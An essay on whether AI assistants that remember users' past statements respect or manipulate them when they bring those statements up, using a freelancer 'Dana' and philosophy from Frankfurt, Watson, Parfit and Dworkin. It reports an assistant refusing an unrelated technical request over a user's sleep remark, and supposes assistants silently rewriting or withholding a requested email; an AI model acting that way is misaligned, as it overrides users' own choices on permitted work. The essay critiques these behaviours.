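# Using People's Past Statements to Change Their Present Choices: Respect or Manipulation?

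## What it means to hold up a person's past statements

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep notes about their users and use them in later conversations. Recommender systems, which choose what a person sees on a video, music or shopping site, work from a similar record of ratings, searches and purchases. Software with such a record can remind someone who is about to choose one thing that they earlier wanted another, as friends and doctors do from memory. People disagree about whether such a reminder respects the person or manipulates them. Manipulation here means, roughly, influence that is wrong because of how it works on someone.

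Suppose that in March Dana tells an assistant, "I want to stop taking weekend work." In September she asks it to draft an email accepting a weekend project. The March sentence is her past statement and the September request is her present choice. Her digital trail is everything the system has stored about her, from old messages to searches and purchases. The assistant could write the email, write it and mention what she said in March, or withhold it until she explains herself.

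Developers want assistants to make this sort of connection. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, lists among its aims that ChatGPT should act consistently with a preference "going forward" once a user has described it. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests for this ability. In its leading example, a user mentions preparing for an important exam and wanting few distractions, and much later asks whether to start a popular new TV series. A good reply has to take account of the exam. The best model tested scored 26 out of 100, against 72 on ordinary questions about facts from earlier in the conversation, though newer models have since replaced those tested. By that standard, an assistant that wrote Dana's email without considering March would probably have failed.

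### How an assistant remembers

The assistant's "memory" of Dana is saved text that the application gives the model again later, although the word suggests that the assistant gets to know her as a colleague would. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) distinguishes three things that people often confuse: what a model learned in training, which is stored in billions of fixed numbers; its context, the text it has to work with during a conversation; and what the surrounding application stores for later. Talking to an assistant almost never changes the model itself. In March the application saves a note about weekend work. In September it places that note alongside Dana's request, and the model replies to the combined text.

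Some notes are saved entries, and others are summaries. When OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote entries only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" has compiled a summary of the user from past chats, including things the user never asked it to keep. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now adds short notes under topic headings during a conversation, without the user having to say "remember this".

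A long history won't fit into the model's context, so the application has to search it. One common method converts pieces of text into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then looks for stored pieces whose numbers are close to those of the current request. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a version for Google's Gemini that can search a person's email, photos and past chats and put the relevant parts into the model's context. Dana's request mentions a weekend project and her March note concerns weekend work, so this kind of search would very likely find the note.

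AI assistants can often draw on a user's past statements without any setup. Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* as of November 2026, but it leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. Gemini's use of past chats is also on by default, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, which announced the feature for all Canadian users in 2026. Gemini's links to Gmail and Google Photos are off until the user turns them on. Microsoft keeps Copilot conversations for 18 months unless the user deletes them sooner. When memory is enabled, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved entries, the user's written instructions, files and connected apps, depending on plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

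Users can inspect and correct much of this, but the controls have gaps. Deleting a chat in Claude does not delete the notes made from it, and ChatGPT's separately saved entries can also remain after the chats they came from are gone. Notes can also move between companies. Google's *Make the switch* offers a way to copy a summary of one's preferences from another assistant into Gemini, so Dana's remark could end up in a product she had never used in March.

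The defaults might also separate a statement from its reason. If Dana wanted her weekends back because of a heart condition, an assistant that stores working habits but not health information could keep her wish without the reason for it.

### From a remark to a reminder

To hold up a person's past statement, a system records it, selects it from everything it has stored, presents it at a particular moment, and asks something of the person. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the others go well.

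A careful record of Dana's sentence would keep her words, the date and some of the circumstances. A careless one might read "Dana does not work weekends", which turns a wish into a fact, or "Dana has trouble saying no to clients", which she never said. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, describes the contents of a memory log as "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". Loomba and Leong give the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery because a friend loves sponge cake. A system that infers too readily concludes that the allergy has gone, and the mistake affects later recommendations. Even an accurate note is incomplete without a date.

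Selection is harder for Dana to judge, because she sees only the statements the assistant brings up. Between March and September she may also have told it that she was short of money, that she missed working with this client, or that one weekend a month would be fine. If the assistant quotes only the March sentence, it quotes her correctly but gives a lopsided account of what she wants. Whoever designs the selection also has their own purposes, and *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* points out that many systems organise memory around the company's goals, such as sales and keeping customers, rather than around the user's projects. A freelance marketplace that takes a commission on every job would have little reason to bring up Dana's wish for free weekends, while an app that sells help with burnout would have a strong reason to do so.

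Even an accurate memory can be unwelcome if it comes up at the wrong time. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of virtual characters and AI companions, chatbots that people treat as a friend or partner, and heard several complaints of this kind. One user, who had been in a low mood two days earlier, was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked if everything was okay. Another asked for something iced to cool down, and the companion reminded them to avoid cold things. "He does not respect my current choice," this user said. Though the drink is a small matter, the exchange has the same structure as Dana's email.

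Eight interviews in the memory-focused round can't show how common such complaints are, and the same people also disliked being forgotten. They enjoyed it when a companion returned to something they had discussed before, such as whether a batch of jasmine had dried. Dana, too, might be annoyed in September if nothing she said in March had made any difference.

The last step, asking something of the person, is easy to overlook because a reminder often looks like plain information. If an assistant writes "You said in March that you wanted to stop taking weekend work" above a draft email, it is inviting Dana to reconsider, or at least to explain herself, even though the sentence contains no explicit request. The assistant can make that invitation easy to decline or make the email depend on her answer.

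### What the assistant holds up

Dana's sentence is only one kind of thing a system might bring back. The table lists six, each with an example that could arise in her case.

| Kind | What it might be in Dana's case |
|---|---|
| Passing remark | She complains about weekend work late one Sunday and never returns to it |
| Rating | She gives a weekend job two stars on a freelance site |
| Goal | She lists free weekends among the things she wants from the year |
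| Resolution | She announces that she has decided to take no weekend jobs after April |
| Standing instruction | She asks the assistant to remind her of this whenever she is about to accept one |
| Inference | She says nothing, and the system concludes from her late-night messages that she is overworked |

These differ in how far Dana committed herself and in whether she had September in mind. A rating records what she thought of one job. A resolution is about future jobs, but it leaves open whether anyone else should enforce it. Only a standing instruction tells the assistant what to do, because it is an explicit earlier request to act in a given way whenever a stated situation arises. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example of something a user might save. Dana's "I want to stop" could be a remark, a goal or a resolution.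 Her tone in March might have shown which she meant, but a one-line note is unlikely to preserve it.

Engineers already sort memories, though along somewhat different lines. OpenAI distinguishes instructions about how to respond, personal constraints such as being vegetarian, and implicit preferences, as when living near San Francisco makes local suggestions relevant. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) describes a test of long-term memory that sorts memories into preferences, activities and goals. The test's simulated users may strengthen, weaken or reverse a preference, while their goals change less often. That is a reasonable choice for a test, but a system that assumed the same of real people would be slow to detect that Dana had given up a goal.

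Inferences deserve the most caution because the person has no words of their own to recognise or take back. Guo and colleagues interviewed a user who had often confided in a companion. The companion took this to mean that the user wanted a listener and not guidance, but the user objected, "I do not need him to be a listener." In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026) imagines an assistant remarking that a person's questions have shifted over three months towards stress, sleep and coping. Blashki, a doctor, sees real clinical promise in this but worries that people accept such portraits too readily. Telling Dana "you want to stop working weekends" because of a pattern in her messages would attribute to her a wish she hadn't stated.

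### What the assistant does with it

The mildest thing an assistant can do is draft the email and mention that Dana said something different in March. It can also ask about the statement, for instance whether this project is an exception. It can use the statement to argue against accepting, telling her that accepting would undo what she set out to do. It can delay the email until she has answered. Or it can alter the email itself, for example by writing a lukewarm acceptance or one that proposes starting on Monday.

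The assistant puts more pressure on Dana when it argues from her past statement than when it only mentions it, and more still when it delays her request. If it alters the result instead, she may never find out. Should she send the lukewarm email without reading it closely, the assistant will have changed her decision without giving her a chance to object. She can at least see a delay, though it can be heavy-handed. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) includes a report of an assistant that cited a user's earlier remark about poor sleep while refusing an unrelated technical request.

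Still, people often want their past statements used silently. A vegetarian doesn't need a reminder of their diet with every recipe. Silent use becomes a problem when the rule is out of date. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to return only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in the field then began to appear as preprints and company reports, which the tool filtered out for months without showing an error. Illingworth noticed only after colleagues kept emailing papers that the tool should have found first.

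Guo and colleagues distinguish permission to keep a piece of information from permission to use it and permission to mention it. Their written instructions for companion models have the model check whether an item is still true, whether the user has closed the subject, whether using the item would add anything, why now is the right time to use it, and how much can be concluded from it. The companion then ignores the item, uses it silently, mentions it or asks first. Two AI judges preferred the resulting replies to those from a simpler prompt, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points over 400 comparisons. No users rated the replies, so the result is weak evidence of what Dana would prefer. The procedure could also make a model too cautious. When a user with two known worries referred to "that thing", one model asked what the user meant without suggesting either worry, and both judges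 thought the reply was worse for it.

### Three ideas and five views

What the assistant should do depends partly on Dana's state of mind, which it can't tell from her request for an email alone. Her March sentence may have expressed a second-order desire, which is a desire about her own desires. She would like to stop wanting the extra work, as a smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes. If she still thinks in September that she should keep her weekends free, but accepts anyway, that is akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own better judgement. If she has come to care more about this kind of project than about free weekends, that is value change. She may also be making an exception that she would have allowed in March if anyone had asked.

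There are five competing views on how the assistant should respond. They rest on different values and different assumptions about how reminders work, whether people's words are a better guide than their behaviour, how far anyone can trust the record, and what happens once an assistant acts on it.

1. Reminding Dana respects her, because it takes seriously what she said she wanted for her own life.
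2. The present choice decides: the weekends are hers to give away in September, and the assistant should write the email.
3. The reminder manipulates her, because it works through the discomfort of seeming inconsistent and gives her no reason that bears on the project.
4. The assistant may hold Dana to her March statement only if she asked it to in advance, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast.
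5. The assistant cannot tell a lapse from a change of mind, so it should ask Dana what has changed and accept her answer.

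## The view that it respects the person

People have opinions about their own motives, and they are glad of some and try to outgrow others. According to the view that a reminder respects Dana, an assistant that only served her latest request would ignore her opinions about her own motives. In March she thought about how she was living and said what she wanted to change. If the assistant mentions this in September, it compares her choice with a standard she set herself, without having to decide how much anyone should work.

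### Desires about desires

The best-known philosophical support for this view comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt argued that the structure of a person's will distinguishes them from other creatures that want things and act to get them. He thought the ability to reason was necessary for being a person, but not enough.

Frankfurt starts with first-order desires, which are desires to do something or not to do it. People usually have several at once, and these can conflict. Dana may want the fee for the project and also want a free Saturday. Frankfurt uses the word "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act. If Dana sends the email because she wants the fee, that desire is her will.

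Second-order desires are desires about first-order ones, and someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug, to understand the patients better, but has no wish to take it. Usually, though, the person wants a particular desire to be the one they act on. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he thinks that having such volitions is what makes someone a person.

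Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three drug addicts who have the same craving and always give in to it. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to win. When the craving wins, this addict can meaningfully say that the force behind the act was not their own. The wanton addict may feel the same conflict but does not care which desire wins. Frankfurt uses "wanton" for a creature without second-order volitions, such as an animal or a very young child, and he thinks adults can act wantonly too. A wanton may be clever about getting what it wants, but it never considers whether to want it. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it faded. This addict could not have had a different will, but Frankfurt holds that they still take the drug freely because they act on a desire they want to act on.

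Dana could be in any of these positions when she asks for the email. She may still want her wish for free weekends to win, but feel herself giving in to the fee or the pleasure of being asked. A reminder would then support that wish. Perhaps she is typing between two meetings and hasn't thought about it, in which case the reminder gives her a chance to. Or she may be glad to be someone who gives up a Saturday for a project like this, and the reminder takes a few seconds of her time. An assistant that always writes the email without comment treats her rather like a wanton, as if her strongest desire at the moment were all there was to know about what she wants.

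Frankfurt's account also gives a reason to prefer a reminder to more forceful help. He thinks people exercise free will when they make their will match their second-order volitions, and that they feel the lack of it when the two match only by "a happy chance" or because of what someone else did.

If the assistant quietly altered the email and the project fell through, Dana would have the free weekend she wanted in March, but she would have played no part in getting it. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) said that human beings are apparently the only creatures capable of taking themselves seriously, and that doing so includes trying to work out what one is up to and whether anything can be done about it. If the assistant reminds Dana instead, it leaves that effort to her.

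### Arguing from what she said

A reminder can also respect Dana as someone to reason with. An assistant could try to change her mind by citing research on burnout, or it could start from what she already thinks. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke used the term *argumentum ad hominem*, which now usually means a personal attack, for pressing someone "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". Arguing this way shows some courtesy, because it doesn't ask the other person to accept a stranger's values. But Locke thought it proved little. If two of Dana's views conflict, that doesn't show which one is mistaken, and it may be the one from March.

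Whether the appeal is fair therefore depends a good deal on how she is allowed to answer it. Walton and Krabbe worked out rules for such exchanges in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They model a discussion as a game in which each participant has a commitment store, a list of the statements they are on record as accepting. A commitment is a public position and need not match what the person privately believes, as Prakken points out in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*. Each move changes the speaker's store in a set way. If *C* is Dana's store before she speaks, the usual rules are as follows.

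| Dana's move | Her store afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claims *p* | *C* ∪ {*p*}, and she must defend *p* if challenged | "I can do this without getting exhausted" |
| Concedes *p* | *C* ∪ {*p*}, with no duty to defend it | "Fine, it is weekend work" |
| Asks why *p* | *C*, unchanged | "Why does that rule out this project?" |
| Gives reasons *S* for *p* | *C* together with at least the reasons in *S* | "I should take it, because I need the money" |
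| Retracts *p* | *C* without *p* | "I don't want that any more" |

If someone's commitments contradict each other, the other participant can demand that they resolve the conflict. They must then give up one commitment, but they choose which. Suppose Dana had said in March, "I will take no weekend work after April." Her plan to accept the project contradicts that, and the assistant could fairly point it out. She could then turn down the project or give up the resolution.

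Dana said that she wanted to stop, and wanting to stop doesn't contradict taking one more job. To conclude that she should refuse, the assistant needs another premise, such as that anyone who wants to stop should decline this project. In Walton and Krabbe's system, the listener may challenge unstated premises like this one as well as stated ones. But if the assistant only quotes her, Dana may not notice the premise, because she may feel that her own words have already settled the matter.

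The rules for taking back a statement are more complicated. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, explains that a discussion needs some retraction, because nobody could change their mind without it, but that too much makes argument impossible. People may withdraw some concessions freely. Others are presumptions, and a person who withdraws one owes an explanation. In Krabbe's example, two people are discussing skating weather, and one asks the other, "You usually trust the almanac. Why not in this case?" An assistant that told Dana she usually turned down weekend work, and asked why this time was different, would put the same burden to explain on her.

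Her March sentence might be even harder to withdraw. Walton and Krabbe call commitments "dark-side" when others can only infer them from a person's background and behaviour, including what the person said outside the present discussion. Krabbe sees value in revealing these commitments, since people may learn what they really think. But one rule he considers would stop a person from retracting such a commitment for the rest of the discussion once it was revealed. Under that rule, Dana could not disown her March wish without ending the conversation.

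That would be a poor rule for an assistant. Krabbe proposes it for discussions that aim to settle a disagreement, where each side needs fixed points on which to build a case, and he expects looser rules where people are deliberating about what to do. Dana is deciding how to spend her own weekend, and the assistant has no case that depends on her consistency. A fair appeal to her March statement should therefore leave her free to give any of these answers:

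- She never said it, or the note gets it wrong.
- She said it, but it doesn't apply to this project.
- She no longer wants it, and would rather not explain why.
- She still wants it, and is taking the project anyway.
- She had forgotten, and would like to decline.

Only the last of these gives the assistant a reason to change the email. If she takes the wish back, the assistant should also correct its notes so that it doesn't hold her to the same wish again in October.

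### Respect in conversation

The rules of argument don't cover tone, timing or whether Dana wanted a discussion. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) address these in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* by asking how a conversational system treats the person using it. They draw on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between admiring someone's merits and giving proper weight to the fact that they are a person. The assistant owes Dana the second kind of respect even if her plans are foolish. Alberts and colleagues divide this respect into duties to affirm a person's autonomy, competence and self-worth.

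Several of the duties support reminding Dana. Affirming her self-worth means taking what she says seriously, and Alberts and colleagues warn that a system can do harm over time if it cannot recall things from earlier conversations that matter to the user. Affirming her competence includes telling her about factors that may affect her choice, and an old wish she has forgotten could be one of them.

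Other duties limit what the assistant may do with the quotation. It should not act on her behalf without permission, so it may not tone down the email. It should let her question and negotiate how it treats her. It should also avoid reducing her to a label or drawing firm conclusions from her past behavior, which is a reason to quote her March sentence rather than tell her that she doesn't work weekends.

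One of the duties, to wait until the user asks for extra help, counts against giving the reminder at all. Dana asked for an email, not advice. An assistant can't easily satisfy this duty fully and also tell her everything that might affect her choice. A single sentence above the finished draft, rather than a paragraph of coaching, seems a reasonable compromise. Alberts and colleagues based the duties on philosophy, healthcare and psychological research into people's need to feel autonomous, capable and connected to others. They did not test how users react when an assistant quotes their own words to them, so the compromise rests on judgement.

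Reminding people of a goal can be disrespectful even when they chose the goal themselves. *Designing Social Actors* (Alberts, 2024) opens with an imagined morning in which a woman's phone nags her about meditation, language practice and exercise. As she eats a croissant, she gets a message from a fitness watch: "Another rest day? That's not what champions do." By the end of the morning she is wondering how she has disappointed all of these apps, though she presumably agreed with their aims when she installed them.

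### Is the wish still hers?

Frankfurt's argument concerns what a person wants now. A sentence that Dana typed six months ago is evidence that she had a second-order volition then, and weaker evidence that she still has it. If she no longer has it in September, she isn't acting unwillingly, and the reminder has no such volition to support. Frankfurt's theory doesn't settle whether her past wish could still have some authority.

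She may never have had a second-order volition. Taken literally, "I want to stop taking weekend work" expresses a first-order desire, because it is about what she does. It expresses a second-order volition only if she meant that she didn't want her desire for extra work to determine what she does. If she had said "I wish I wanted weekends off", she might have been like the doctor who wants to feel a craving without acting on it. Someone who loves her job can be curious about having a calmer temperament without intending to turn work down.

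Frankfurt also did not claim that second-order volitions are wise. He accepted that people can form them on a whim, and can be ambivalent or deceive themselves about them. His example of a decisive commitment is someone who wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work. Dana may have become that sort of person by September, in which case Frankfurt's theory favours the email.

### Why should a higher desire count for more?

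Watson (1975) raises a deeper objection in *Free Agency*. Suppose Dana wants the fee, wants her Saturday, and wants her desire for her Saturday to be the one she acts on. Watson points out that the last of these is just another desire, so adding it to the conflict doesn't explain why any of them should have special standing. Dana might not care whether it prevails, which would make her a wanton about her second-order desires. A third-order desire would raise the same problem.

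Frankfurt anticipated this objection in his 1971 paper. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson found this arbitrary because it seemed to amount to refusing to continue the series of higher-order desires.

Watson instead distinguishes what people value from what they merely desire. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. A person's values are the principles and ends they would set out "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment" as making for a good life. Watson also thinks people usually first ask which course of action is worth taking, and only then, if at all, which of their desires should move them.

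This partly justifies the reminder. If Dana spoke calmly in March and is replying to a flattering offer in September, her earlier words may be the better guide to her values. Watson describes desires that make something seem worthwhile only while the craving lasts. But a complaint at the end of an exhausting Sunday hardly comes from a calm moment.

People can also state values that aren't their own. Watson gives the example of someone who was brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong, and who still recoils from it after seeing no reason to stay married. Dana may likewise have said that she should protect her weekends because everyone around her says so. Lecture notes from Pomona College suggest looking for cases in which someone would be freer acting on a desire they wish they didn't have. One such case could be a woman who grew up hearing that ambition was selfish and who wishes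 she cared less about her work.

*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) traces Frankfurt's replies to Watson in later essays. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness", Frankfurt compared a decision about one's desires to checking a sum. Someone could go on checking for ever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once the results agree and they have no reason to expect a different one. Likewise, a person can stop questioning a desire when they have no remaining conflict or doubt about it, and deciding in its favour makes it fully their own. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt put less weight on the decision. He argued that a person is wholehearted about a desire when they are satisfied with it, meaning that they have no tendency to change their condition.

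The reply is a reasonable answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it weakens the case for reminders, because a desire's authority now depends on whether the person is settled about it rather than on its higher rank. Dana could be wholehearted about free weekends or about the project. One sentence from March can't show that she had no contrary inclinations then, and her request for the email suggests that she has at least one now.

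Using Dana's past statements also risks taking sides against part of her. Peeters draws on the philosopher David Velleman, who argued that people who identify with some of their motives may be mistaking an ideal image of themselves for who they are. Dana may have been describing the person she would like to be, and the Dana who enjoys being needed by clients is no less real. The philosopher Scanlon suggests that a desire is someone's own because of its role in their life and its relation to their other desires, whether or not they freely adopted it. By that test, Dana's liking for the work may be as much her own as her wish to do less of it.

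Even a clear record of Dana's values would not settle what she should do. Watson later conceded, in "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), that people can freely do something other than what they value most. Dana might think a quiet weekend would be better for her and knowingly take the project anyway because it sounds like fun.

The assistant therefore has only a modest justification for a reminder, which is that Dana can judge her own motives and may want to know about an earlier judgement she could still hold. It can't claim to speak for the real Dana against a passing impulse. This justifies adding a sentence above the draft, but not delaying the draft or arguing with her about it. The justification is weak if the assistant has only a stray remark to go on. It is much stronger if she said the same thing calmly on several occasions and has since turned down three weekend jobs, because she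 might then be surprised if the assistant drafted an acceptance for the fourth without mentioning what she had said.

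## The view that the present choice decides

If Dana still holds the judgement she made in March, a reminder may help her act on it. If she no longer holds it, anyone who wants the assistant to keep arguing for it has to explain why her former wish should count against her current one. According to the view that the present choice decides, there is no good explanation. On this view, a past statement has no authority of its own, and the assistant should write the email.

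### Do past desires count?

The philosopher Richard Brandt described a six-year-old boy who decides he wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Few people would think the man has any reason to ride it at fifty if the idea no longer appeals to him. But a child knows almost nothing about being fifty, so his wish is easier to dismiss than an adult's past wishes.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses several of these while arguing against the theory that people have most reason to do whatever best fulfils all their desires over their whole lives. If it makes no difference when someone has a desire, the theory seems to require people to keep trying to fulfil desires they no longer have.

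Parfit first sets aside desires that are "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if they still feel like swimming then. If they don't, the earlier desire can be ignored. Many desires for enjoyment are like this, because fulfilling them after they have gone brings no satisfaction.

Other desires don't have this condition. Parfit imagines hearing a stranger on a train describe her ambitions, and strongly wanting her to succeed, while knowing that they will never meet again and that his concern will fade. He wants her to succeed even after he stops caring. He also imagines working for fifty years to save Venice, making regular payments to a fund, and then losing interest because of a new passion. If strong desires count for more the longer they last, and he has only a few years to live, his old desire could outweigh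 everything he wants from then on. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he doesn't want to continue and never will.

In another of Parfit's examples, from the age of 7 to 24 a man wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later came to prefer another career. He has since lost the desire without deciding that poetry matters any less. Parfit thinks most people would find it hard to believe that the man now has a strong reason to write poems.

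Dana's wish was probably at least partly conditional. If she wanted free weekends in order to enjoy them, the wish would lapse once she stopped caring about them. She may well have meant it to hold even if a client made a tempting offer, but probably not if she came to love weekend work. But if she wanted to be at home for her daughter's sake, her wish was closer to Parfit's hope for the stranger than to the swim.

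The case against giving her March sentence any authority can allow for all of these possibilities:

- If she still wants free weekends, her present wish gives her a reason to decline, and the sentence is only evidence of that wish.
- If the wish was conditional and has gone, it no longer applies.
- If she has changed her mind about what is worth wanting, following the old wish would mean acting on a judgement she now rejects.
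- If she has simply lost interest in something she once wanted unconditionally, she is in the same position as the man who wanted to be a poet.

Parfit allows for people who see their own change of mind as a corruption. Dana might think she saw things more clearly in March, before the flattery and the money. If so, she still believes what she believed in March, even if she cares about it less, and the assistant can appeal to her present belief.

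The argument is weakest when someone has lost an unconditional desire without changing their mind, because it then relies on an intuition that not everyone will share. Parfit discusses the claim that a person's life goes less well if Venice is destroyed after they die, so their life's work was in vain. He thinks this claim is defensible, but no more so than the opposite view. If the claim is right, a desire can matter after the person has stopped having it.

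### The dispute over Margo

Medical ethicists have argued about this at length because some patients can no longer confirm or withdraw what they once said. A competent person can write an advance directive with instructions for their care in case they lose the ability to decide. The claim that such earlier decisions keep their authority is called precedent autonomy. Agnieszka Jaworska's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the usual legal order of priority. Whoever decides for the patient should follow the directive if there is one. Otherwise they should work out what the patient would have chosen, and turn to the patient's general interests only if they know too little to do that.

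The best-known case is Margo, whom the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo has advanced dementia and, as Shelton and Geppert describe her, spends hours happily gazing at the same magazines. Dworkin asks readers to suppose that, before her illness, she formally asked not to be treated for any life-threatening disease if she became demented, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

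Dworkin thought her doctors should respect the earlier request. He argued that people have experiential interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, and critical interests in what they value becoming a reality. In *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, Bae illustrates experiential interests with a casual golfer, who has an interest in playing only because it is fun. A parent's interest in a child's success is a critical interest, as is a sailor's interest in preserving a beautiful wooden boat. Dworkin thought it made sense to look after the boat for the sailor's sake even after his death.

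Margo enjoyed her magazines, but Dworkin held that her wish to avoid what she saw as the indignity of dementia was a critical interest, and that it remained hers after she had forgotten it. He also thought that she had lost her autonomy, by which he meant the ability to act on real preferences and convictions, or from one's character and sense of self. Since she could no longer replace the interests she had chosen for herself, he thought they were still her most important ones.

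The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser had argued for the opposite conclusion in 1986. She reasoned that a decision about treatment can affect only the patient's present and future. Carers may regret that someone's earlier interests went unfulfilled, but they can't fulfil them now, and they should do what is best for the patient as he or she is now. In Margo's case, that would favour the antibiotics. Dworkin's boat example partly answers this argument, since it suggests that people can still satisfy some past interests.

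Dresser's other, more radical argument draws on Parfit's account of personal identity to suggest that someone new may emerge as dementia progresses (Rutenkroger, *Navigating dementia and delirium*). On theories of this kind, a person survives over time through psychological connections such as memory and character. If dementia has destroyed enough of these connections, doctors are applying one person's directive to someone else.

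Some philosophers who accept a break of this kind still side with the earlier person. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that if the patient is no longer a person, the earlier person has something like a property right over what happens to the patient, as people have over their own corpses. Jeff McMahan thinks that the same individual survives, but has less reason at one stage of life to be concerned about another as the connections between the stages weaken. He still gives priority to the earlier person's interests, partly because he thinks a severely demented patient has no strong interest in continuing to live. Jaworska disagrees, arguing that a bad period at the end of a life can do only limited damage to the story of that life, while the patient's survival is at stake now.

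Jaworska's main objection to Dworkin, published in 1999, concerns people who are less ill than Margo. She points out that his definition of autonomy combines the ability to value something with the ability to work out how to act on it. A person in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to plan a visit but still care deeply about their family. Suppose a woman once valued her independence above everything and asked not to be kept alive with dementia. If she no longer cares about independence but values her relatives, Jaworska thinks her present values should decide and carers should help her act on them.

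For Jaworska, then, it matters whether a patient still values something or only enjoys it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin sets a lower threshold. She thinks controlling one's experience by making choices is central to autonomy, so a patient's preferences can deserve protection even when they don't reflect deeper values. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, argues instead that decision-makers should ask only what the patient would authentically prefer, and should look beyond the patient's past decisions to find out.

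### Dana can still decide

None of these positions gives the assistant good grounds for overruling Dana. Dworkin, who offers the leading defence of precedent autonomy, lets Margo's earlier wishes prevail because she can no longer govern her own life. He didn't think losing the ability to make complicated medical decisions was enough, and Dana still has that ability. In September she can understand the offer, compare it with a free weekend and explain what she cares about, so his view would leave the decision with her.

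The two cases also differ in practice. Margo's directive was a formal document about the situation that later arose, whereas Dana may have been grumbling on a Sunday night. Nobody can find out from Margo whether she still endorses her directive, but the assistant can simply ask Dana about what she said in March. Self-binding directives in psychiatry do let clinicians overrule a patient's later refusal, but only because the patient asked them to.

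Dworkin's distinction is still useful for judging how much a past statement might matter to Dana. If she wanted weekends off because she was tired, and she has since recovered, there is little point in protecting that interest. She would lose more by forgetting if she wanted them because she thought a good life for her meant being around while her daughter was small, though it is up to her to say whether she still thinks so.

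### How much people expect to change

When people say what they want for the future, they often assume they will still want it when the time comes. If they tend to underestimate how much they will change, that is another reason to give past statements less weight. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reported such a tendency in studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Most participants came through the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about 80% of that group were women.

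In the first study, 7,519 people filled in a short personality questionnaire, then filled it in again either as they would have answered ten years earlier or as they expected to answer ten years later. The researchers compared the predictions of people of a given age with the recollections of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. The researchers found similar gaps when they asked 2,717 people about values such as security and success, and 7,130 people about preferences such as favourite food, favourite music and best friend.

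The older people might have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check, Quoidbach and colleagues used a separate American survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. They calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed, with higher figures meaning less change. The figure was 0.52 for measured change, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change and predict too little, though the two groups had answered different questionnaires.

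A smaller study of 170 people measured the mistake in dollars. Some participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others said they would pay $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the second group knew things the first could not. For instance, they might have disliked the band's later albums or already seen it many times.

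The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a more serious problem. *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains it with an imaginary person who scores 50 out of 100 for extraversion and expects to move 15 points over the decade, but doesn't know in which direction. The possible scores are 35 and 65, so the best single prediction is their average, 50. So the researchers would record that someone who was certain of changing had predicted no change. When commenters on Ellenberg's blog reanalysed the data that allowed it, the effect largely disappeared.

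The study of preferences had a similar weakness, as Berreby explained in an article about Ellenberg's criticism. Suppose each of five preferences has a 30% chance of changing. A person should then expect one or two changes (5 × 0.3 = 1.5), but each preference is still more likely to stay the same than to change. Predicting "the same" for all five would therefore be sensible, but it would still look like an illusion. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". People again predicted less change than those ten years older reported, but this result depended on memory and on a vague question.

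A later study, Harris and Busseri's *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (2019), had better data on a different subject. It followed 2,390 American adults who rated their lives from 0 to 10, predicted their rating in ten years, and rated their lives again about nine years later. About 38% predicted the amount of change correctly, 26% expected too much and 36% expected too little.

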